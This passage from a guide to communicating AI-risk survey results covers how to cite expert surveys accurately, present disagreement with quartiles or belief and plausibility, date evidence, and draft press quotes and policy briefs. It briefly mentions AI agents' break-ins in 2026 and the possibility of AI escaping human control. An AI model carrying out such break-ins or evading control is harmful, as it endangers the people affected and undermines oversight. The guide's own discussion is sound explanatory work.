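Half of the "both" arm reads the shared claim first, which also allows a rough test of order. With 785 people in each half, the test could easily miss a difference of 0.1. Researchers who care mainly about which sentence should come first would do better to drop the control group and assign its 1,570 people to this arm.

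Asking participants the same questions again two weeks later would show whether any effect lasts. If 30% don't come back, the study needs to start with about 2,240 people per arm, or about 9,000 in all. The follow-up would be worth the money because writers want readers to remember what the experts said, and the Harvard survey measured views only on the same evening.

The researchers should also decide beforehand what they would recommend if the outcomes conflict. The figure could raise perceived seriousness by 0.2 but leave readers believing that all experts say 10%. A newspaper editor should not call that a success, though a campaigner might. A newspaper could test part of this more cheaply by showing random halves of its readers different headlines on the same article and asking them two questions at the end. Clicks alone would show which headline gets attention, but not whether readers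 trusted or understood it.

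## Writing and checking the message

No one has yet tested whether a message works better when it opens with a shared claim or with a probability figure, so writers have to choose on other grounds, mainly accuracy and what the message asks people to do. A workable procedure is to name the group of experts, choose a shared claim that fits the request, state the disagreement in the same passage, date the evidence, and check the result. Starting with the group is safest because a writer who starts with a striking number may attribute it to whichever group sounds most authoritative.

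### Name the group

"Experts" can mean AI researchers, company employees, forecasters or people who work on catastrophic risks. In the surveys, these groups' median estimates range from about 0.4% to 25%. "AI researchers who answered a survey" is clumsier than "experts", but readers know whom it covers.

Organizers sometimes describe the limits of their own sample. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Palisade admits the sample isn't representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and a disproportionate number came from safety teams. It is accurate to write "Twelve current and former employees, many from safety teams, told Palisade", but "AI company staff believe" would generalize beyond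 the sample.

Asking two groups nearly the same question doesn't make their answers comparable. The organizers of the Harvard book talk adapted their question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, yet their audience's median before the talk was ten times the researchers'. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several likely reasons besides the audience's self-selection: the audience's question assumed that AI companies proceed unimpeded, the audience picked from ranges, and more than two years had passed since the survey.

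Writers also need to take care when attributing a joint report's conclusions to individuals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual who worked on it, or the governments that supported it. A writer can therefore cite the report's conclusions, but can't use it to show that its chair, Yoshua Bengio, or any other contributor personally holds them.

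### Choose a claim that fits the request

A shared claim fits a request if its truth would be a reason to do what the message asks for. The AI Impacts surveys contain several such claims besides the one about safety research. In 2023, for example, Grace and colleagues asked 912 researchers whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 could know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% thought this was more likely than not.

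| Request | Shared claim | What the writer still has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| More money for safety research | In December 2024, 72% of researchers wanted society to give it more priority | How much money, and for which research |
| Human review of important AI decisions | In 2023, only 20% thought users in 2028 would probably be able to know an AI system's true reasons | That reviewers would catch the mistakes |
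| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | In 2023, 73% said AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserves substantial or extreme concern | That screening would stop those groups |
| A slowdown in AI development | None in that series; 34% preferred slower progress in December 2024 | Nearly everything |

Requests for information are especially suitable when evidence is uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) presents preliminary evidence that AI progress could radically accelerate once AI systems do most AI research, while noting that "much uncertainty" remains. It recommends that policymakers get a better view of how far companies have automated this work. Someone who doubts that an explosion will happen can still want that information. The paper also calls for ways to "steer and constrain" an explosion. Developing such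 methods is still preparation, but using them on a company would need a stronger argument.

### State the disagreement in the same passage

A quotation from page one won't include a caveat on page nine, so the disagreement belongs next to the claim. The simplest version is an admission like the one in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*: "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". This is honest, but readers can't tell from it whether the contributors' estimates differ by a factor of two or ten thousand.

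Here are the answers from the December 2024 survey in five formats:

| Format | The 2024 answers in this format | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Estimates ran from close to zero to 100% | One or two people set it |
| Quartiles | A quarter answered 1% or less, a quarter answered 25% or more, and the median was 10% | Several numbers to take in |
| Share above a threshold | 51% answered 10% or more, and 26% answered 25% or more | The writer picks the threshold |
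| "If built soon" and "overall" | Unavailable, because the published results give no such split | Few surveys ask for both |
| Likelihood and confidence | Unlikely, with low confidence | Sounds reassuring |

**Ranges** are short and usually true, but they don't show where most people stand. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by 11 well-known people, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Without LeCun, the lowest figure would be 10%. In the survey, about half the answers were below 10%, so a reader who takes the list as a sample of expert opinion will wrongly think low estimates are rare.

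The list also mixes estimates of different events. Paul Christiano's 46%, from a 2023 post, is his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post he put the chance that most humans die in that period at 20%.

Quartiles are the best choice for most purposes, since they give the low and high answers equal space and a few extreme respondents can't change them much. A writer with room for a chart can copy the one in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, which plots the median, the middle half and the middle 90% of the 2023 answers on a logarithmic scale. The step from 0.1% to 1% is as wide on this scale as the step from 10% to 100%, so the disagreement among people with low estimates stays visible. A logarithmic scale can't show zero, so the caption should report how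 many people gave exactly that answer.

The share of experts who answered above a threshold is easy to say aloud. A writer can guard against picking a convenient threshold by adding one that weakens the message. For example, "Half answered 10% or more, and a quarter answered 1% or less" is harder to criticize than either figure alone.

**Separate figures for "if built soon" and "overall"** show whether people disagree about the technology or about what society will do with it. The person who started the discussion in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends at least this split, because how hard it is to handle superintelligence and how competently humanity will handle it are different questions. The two figures have a fixed relation:

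P(catastrophe) = P(built soon) × P(catastrophe if built soon) + P(not built soon) × P(catastrophe if not)

Suppose two people both put the overall chance of catastrophe at 10%, and at 1% if nobody builds superintelligence soon. One thinks there is a 20% chance that someone builds it soon and a 46% chance of catastrophe if so. The other thinks those chances are 90% and 11%. They would give the same answer in a survey that asked only for the overall chance, but they disagree widely about how likely superintelligence is soon and how dangerous it would be.

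The closest question to an "if built" estimate in the AI Impacts surveys is from 2023, and it asked respondents to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% and the mean 9%. The mean for the general question, which made no such assumption, was 16.2%. Assuming very capable machines ought to raise the estimate, so the difference probably comes from the format of the first question, which had respondents divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Presenting the 9% and the 16.2% as "if built" and "overall" estimates would therefore be misleading.

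One commenter in the forum discussion objected to the condition "using present techniques" because he expected developers to use different techniques by the time they can build superintelligence. He thought the figure could therefore greatly overstate the danger, and that people would quote it as a forecast anyway. Keeping the condition in the same clause as the number makes it harder to misquote the number this way.

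### Likelihood and confidence

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) separates how probable an outcome is from how well founded the finding is. According to the IPCC's *Technical Summary*, *confidence* is a verbal rating based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far the experts agree, while *likelihood* is a probability. The panel follows the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which sets five levels of confidence from "very low" to "very high" and fixed ranges for the likelihood words. R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021) lists "likely" as 66–100% and "extremely unlikely" as 0–5%. "Unlikely" means 0–33%.

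At least 74% of the answers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey fall in the "unlikely" range. It would therefore be correct on this scale to write that "three quarters of AI researchers consider an AI catastrophe unlikely", but most readers would conclude that researchers aren't worried. R Street Institute notes that risk depends on consequences as well as likelihood, so an improbable event with a huge impact can be the greater risk.

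Readers may also take "low confidence" to mean that the experts doubt the danger, when they doubt their own estimate. It's better to write out that the true chance could be higher or lower. A writer shouldn't turn a survey median into a likelihood rating either. On the climate panel, a team of authors reads the evidence and agrees on a term together, and no such team has rated the chance of an AI catastrophe.

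When scientists poorly understand the processes behind an outcome, Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to describe the factors that govern it without assigning a confidence level. This advice suits AI better than their scales do. A message about AI might explain that the danger depends on how fast capabilities grow and whether developers can verify what a system will do.

The confidence scale is more useful for shared claims. The evidence that nobody can yet give quantified safety assurances is fairly good, so a writer could reasonably express both the agreement and the disagreement by giving her own rating: "We have high confidence that developers can't yet guarantee these systems are safe, and low confidence in any estimate of how likely a catastrophe is."

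### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes replacing the single probability with a pair of numbers. Lohn's example is a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the *belief* that a star comes up is 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so the *plausibility* is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers measures ignorance.

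The same arithmetic works for a person's judgment about AI. This illustration uses invented numbers:

| Where the weight of the evidence goes | Share |
|---|---|
| Points to catastrophe | 5% |
| Points against catastrophe | 60% |
| Undecided | 35% |

Belief is the share of the evidence that points to catastrophe, 5%. Plausibility is the share that does not point against it, 100% − 60% = 40%. A careful way to say this is "I see little evidence that a catastrophe will happen, but the evidence I have falls well short of ruling one out."

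A single probability can't express this difference. Someone who answers 10% might think that 10% of the evidence points to catastrophe and 90% points against it, with none undecided, so the plausibility is 10%. Someone else might think that 1% points to it, 9% points against it, and 90% is undecided. Lohn's formula divides the share for by the sum of the shares for and against, so the second person's probability is also 10%, but their plausibility is 91%. The AI Impacts median could reflect either view, so nobody can convert it into belief and plausibility.

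Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He shows that the skeptical and concerned groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose estimates were 0.1% and 25%, could in principle have judged the evidence for catastrophe equally strong, with a belief of 0.05%. They would then have disagreed only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they didn't know. From the reasons the groups gave, however, he expects that they also disagreed about the evidence for it.

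The method has at least three problems for a writer:

- **The link to probability depends on a convention.** In the illustration, Lohn's formula gives 5/65, or about 7.7%. Splitting the undecided 35% evenly between the two sides gives 22.5%. Both lie between the belief and the plausibility, and the evidence doesn't favor either.
- **Combining experts gives erratic results.** Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each is certain of safety for the rest, one standard rule gives a combined belief and plausibility of 4.2%, and another gives 3% and 32%. If the rest is ignorance, the results are 32% and 100%. Lohn calls such varied outcomes an important shortcoming.
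- **Ignorance alone produces high plausibility.** Someone who knows nothing about a subject has a belief of 0% and a plausibility of 100% for any disaster at all, so a high plausibility on its own is no more informative than "it cannot be ruled out".

Lohn replies that clarity in describing risk, rather than accuracy, is the main reason to move away from probability. The two questions seem more useful for that than the numbers. A writer can ask an expert both questions and report the answers in words. If the writer includes the numbers, belief and plausibility should appear together, because a headline writer who sees only the plausibility figure will turn it into "a 40% chance of catastrophe".

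### Date the evidence

Writers should give the month when people answered the survey, which can be long before publication. Calling the December 2024 survey "new", for example, would suggest that respondents knew about the AI agents' break-ins of 2026.

Portfolio reports when researchers thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The share who wanted more safety research hardly changed between the last two surveys, so an old survey is a better source on support for safety research than on timing. The median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was stable from 2022 to 2023 and then doubled, so it should always be given with its survey date.

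The Cybernews poll that Sandle reported is more recent than the AI Impacts survey but far smaller, so it isn't necessarily better evidence. A writer who wants current opinion can cite both and say which is larger.

The message also needs to state the time span the probability covers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes avoiding extinction during a fixed period from avoiding it for good, and notes that neither probability is informative without its time span and assumptions. The general AI Impacts question had no deadline, so adding "this century" or "soon" to its results would be inaccurate.

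### A press quote

A spokesperson who has time for two sentences might write this:

> AI researchers agree there's a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. We need to slow down before it's too late.

Researchers don't agree on 10%, which was the median. The question included disasters that people survive. The quote has no date, and the second sentence borrows the researchers' authority for a slowdown that about a third of them preferred. A corrected version:

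> Most of the AI researchers who answered a December 2024 survey wanted more research on reducing AI's risks. The researchers disagreed widely about the danger. About a quarter put the chance of human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

"Who answered a December 2024 survey" gives the group and the date in six words. "Most" is easier to say than "72%", and the speaker can supply the number if a reporter asks. "Wanted" is in the past tense because opinions may have changed since. "Or something comparably bad" is vague, but it stops the listener from thinking the figures cover extinction alone. The two quarters give low and high estimates equal space, so neither side can complain of being left out.

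Editors often print only one of the two sentences, so each has to be accurate on its own. The second sentence therefore begins with "The researchers" instead of "They". If the speaker wants a slowdown, she can say "I think we should slow down" to make clear that the opinion is hers.

### A paragraph in a policy brief

A brief has room for the evidence and the argument. The faulty draft below connects them badly:

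> Experts warn that loss of control over AI cannot be ruled out, and a recent survey put the risk of extinction at 10%. The government should therefore halt development of the most advanced systems.

"Cannot be ruled out" doesn't justify a halt without further argument, and the survey was nearly two years old by late 2026. The revision below asks for something the evidence supports:

> We recommend that the government spend $50 million a year on research into reducing AI's risks. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and about one in ten of those invited replied. Of those who answered the question, 72% wanted society to give such research more priority. They disagreed widely about the danger. When asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, about a quarter answered 1% or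 less, half answered 10% or more, and a quarter answered 25% or more. Only 34% preferred slower AI progress, so the survey does not show support for a slowdown. It also predates the security incidents of 2026. We think the research is worth funding even if the chance is only 1%, because the potential loss is so large.

| Words in the brief | Reason for them |
|---|---|
| "$50 million a year" | A reader can weigh a specific cost against the evidence |
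| "about one in ten of those invited replied" | A critic will find the response rate, so the brief should mention it first |
| "such research" | The 72% endorsed research on AI's risks, not regulation |
| "similarly permanent and severe loss of human power" | This keeps the survey's broad definition |
| "Only 34% preferred slower AI progress" | It stops officials from citing the brief for a policy it doesn't support |
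| "In our judgment" | The survey didn't ask whether a 1% risk justifies the spending |

The last sentence of the brief needs arithmetic to support it. If 8 billion lives are worth $8 quadrillion, the value invented for the earlier worked example, then a 1% chance of losing everyone is an expected loss of $80 trillion. One year of the program is worth its cost if it removes one part in 1.6 million of that risk. An official may dispute the value of a life or doubt that the program would remove any risk, but she can see which assumption she is disputing. To recommend a halt, the writer would need a similar calculation with a much larger cost and an honest estimate of the chance that the halt backfires.

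### An answer to "what is your p(doom)?"

Interviewers ask this without saying what counts as doom. A speaker caught off guard might answer:

> Probably around 20%, which is about what most experts think.

This has no event, deadline or condition, and most experts do not think so. Someone who has estimates can give the following answer, in which the numbers are invented:

> If you mean human extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100, I'd say 5% to 20% overall. If companies build superintelligence in the next ten years with today's safety methods, I'd say 15% to 40%. Those are judgments, because nobody can calculate this, and researchers' estimates range from close to zero to near certainty. I'm much more confident that no one can yet show such a system would stay under control, so I want independent testing before anyone builds one.

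The speaker defines the event before giving a number, which shows the interviewer that the question was unclear. Her ranges are wide because she can't honestly be more exact. She reports other researchers' answers so the audience doesn't take hers as the field's view. She finishes with a claim she is surer of and a request that follows from it, which gives the interviewer something besides the number to ask about next.

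The two ranges also have to be consistent. If the speaker thinks there is a 30% chance that companies build superintelligence that way, the middle of her conditional range (27.5%) adds about 8 percentage points to the overall risk, which fits her overall range. If she thought the chance was 90%, it would add about 25 points, and her overall range would be too low.

A speaker without an estimate shouldn't invent one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind once declined to give his estimate because he wasn't particularly confident in it and thought the habit of asking for off-the-cuff figures "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". A refusal on its own can sound evasive, so it helps to add the closing sentence of the model answer, which doesn't depend on a figure.

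In his 10% answer to the BBC, as International Business Times quotes it, Geoffrey Hinton gives an event and a deadline and admits ignorance. The quoted answer doesn't specify whether the 10% assumes that governments act, which someone using his figure to argue for regulation would need to know.

### Faults to look for

| Fault | How it shows | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| "All experts agree" | "All", "the experts" or "scientists agree" with no percentage | Give the share and the group |
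| Missing denominator | A percentage with no "of whom", or a count of signers with no total | Say who answered and how many did not |
| Broad definition presented as a narrow one | "Extinction" or "wipe out" where the question also covered disempowerment or financial losses | Copy the definition from the questionnaire |
| Weak claim attached to a costly policy | "Therefore" after "cannot be ruled out" or "deserves attention" | Ask for less, or supply the missing argument |
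| Disagreement left out | One median or one person's figure, with no spread | Add quartiles, or a share at each end |
| Out-of-date survey | "Recent", "now" or the present tense, with no month | Give the month when people answered |

The first fault appeared in TIME's statement that researchers "all agree" on prioritizing safety research. The most common fault is probably presenting a broad definition as a narrow one. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens by reporting a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That sentence leaves out disempowerment. It also combines the 5% median from the general question with a loose version of the loss-of-control question, which had a median of 10%. Academic writers make similar mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes 14.4%, the mean for the question with a hundred-year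 limit, as "extinction risk", although that question also included disempowerment.

IDM handled a broad definition better. It warned in its headline that AI risks could turn catastrophic by 2030, then explained in its second sentence that "catastrophe" included losses of more than $100 billion.

A message that leaves out disagreement can also leave out researchers' optimism. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68.3% of respondents thought that very capable machines were more likely to have good effects than bad ones in the long run, though nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About 55% of the 671 people who answered another question said that concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Saying that "AI researchers share the public's fears" would therefore misrepresent many of them, even if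 the message also included an accurate median estimate.

### The final checks

1. **Go back to the question.** Find the exact wording, the number of people who answered it and the month, and compare them with the draft. Superlatives need checking too. AI Impacts describes its 2024 survey of 1,580 people as the largest of AI researchers "conducted at the time", but lists 2,778 respondents for the 2023 survey on the same page.
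2. **Read each sentence alone.** If a sentence is misleading without the one after it, join them or rewrite it.
3. **Remove the expert evidence and read the request.** If the request now seems to have no reason behind it, the writer was relying on the experts' authority for a policy that they may not support.
4. **Try the draft on a named skeptic and a named alarmed expert.** Each should be able to accept it as a true statement, whether or not they like the message.

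The fourth check works best with real people who have published their views. For the skeptic, a writer could choose Arvind Narayanan, who set out his objection to numerical estimates with Sayash Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. At the other end, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Their likely reactions to four sentences are guesses from those statements:

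| Sentence | Narayanan | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| "Research shows a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe." | Rejects it, because the figure is a judgment | Probably rejects it for the same reason |
| "Experts fear that we are about to lose control of AI." | Rejects it, because many experts don't | Might accept it for himself, but not for experts in general |
| "AI may one day pose risks that deserve study." | Accepts it | Rejects "one day" |
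| "AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 disagreed widely about the risk, but most wanted more safety research." | Accepts it | Accepts it |

A writer who imagined only skeptical readers would approve the third sentence. Cautious writers are probably more likely to understate a danger than to exaggerate it, because understatement feels responsible.

Both experts might also say that the fourth sentence leaves out what matters most to them. The sentence would still be true, but if the message contained nothing else, Christiano would have a fair complaint, because readers wouldn't learn that some experts think the danger is close. Adding the quartiles, or a sentence that attributes his warning to him by name, would fix this.

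Asking the two experts is better than guessing. When that isn't possible, a colleague who disagrees with the writer can stand in for whichever expert the writer finds less sympathetic.

A sentence can pass all four checks and still be too vague to be useful. Narayanan and Christiano would both accept "AI could have serious consequences", but an official couldn't use it to decide whether to fund anything. In that case, the writer should go back to the second step and look for a more specific claim.
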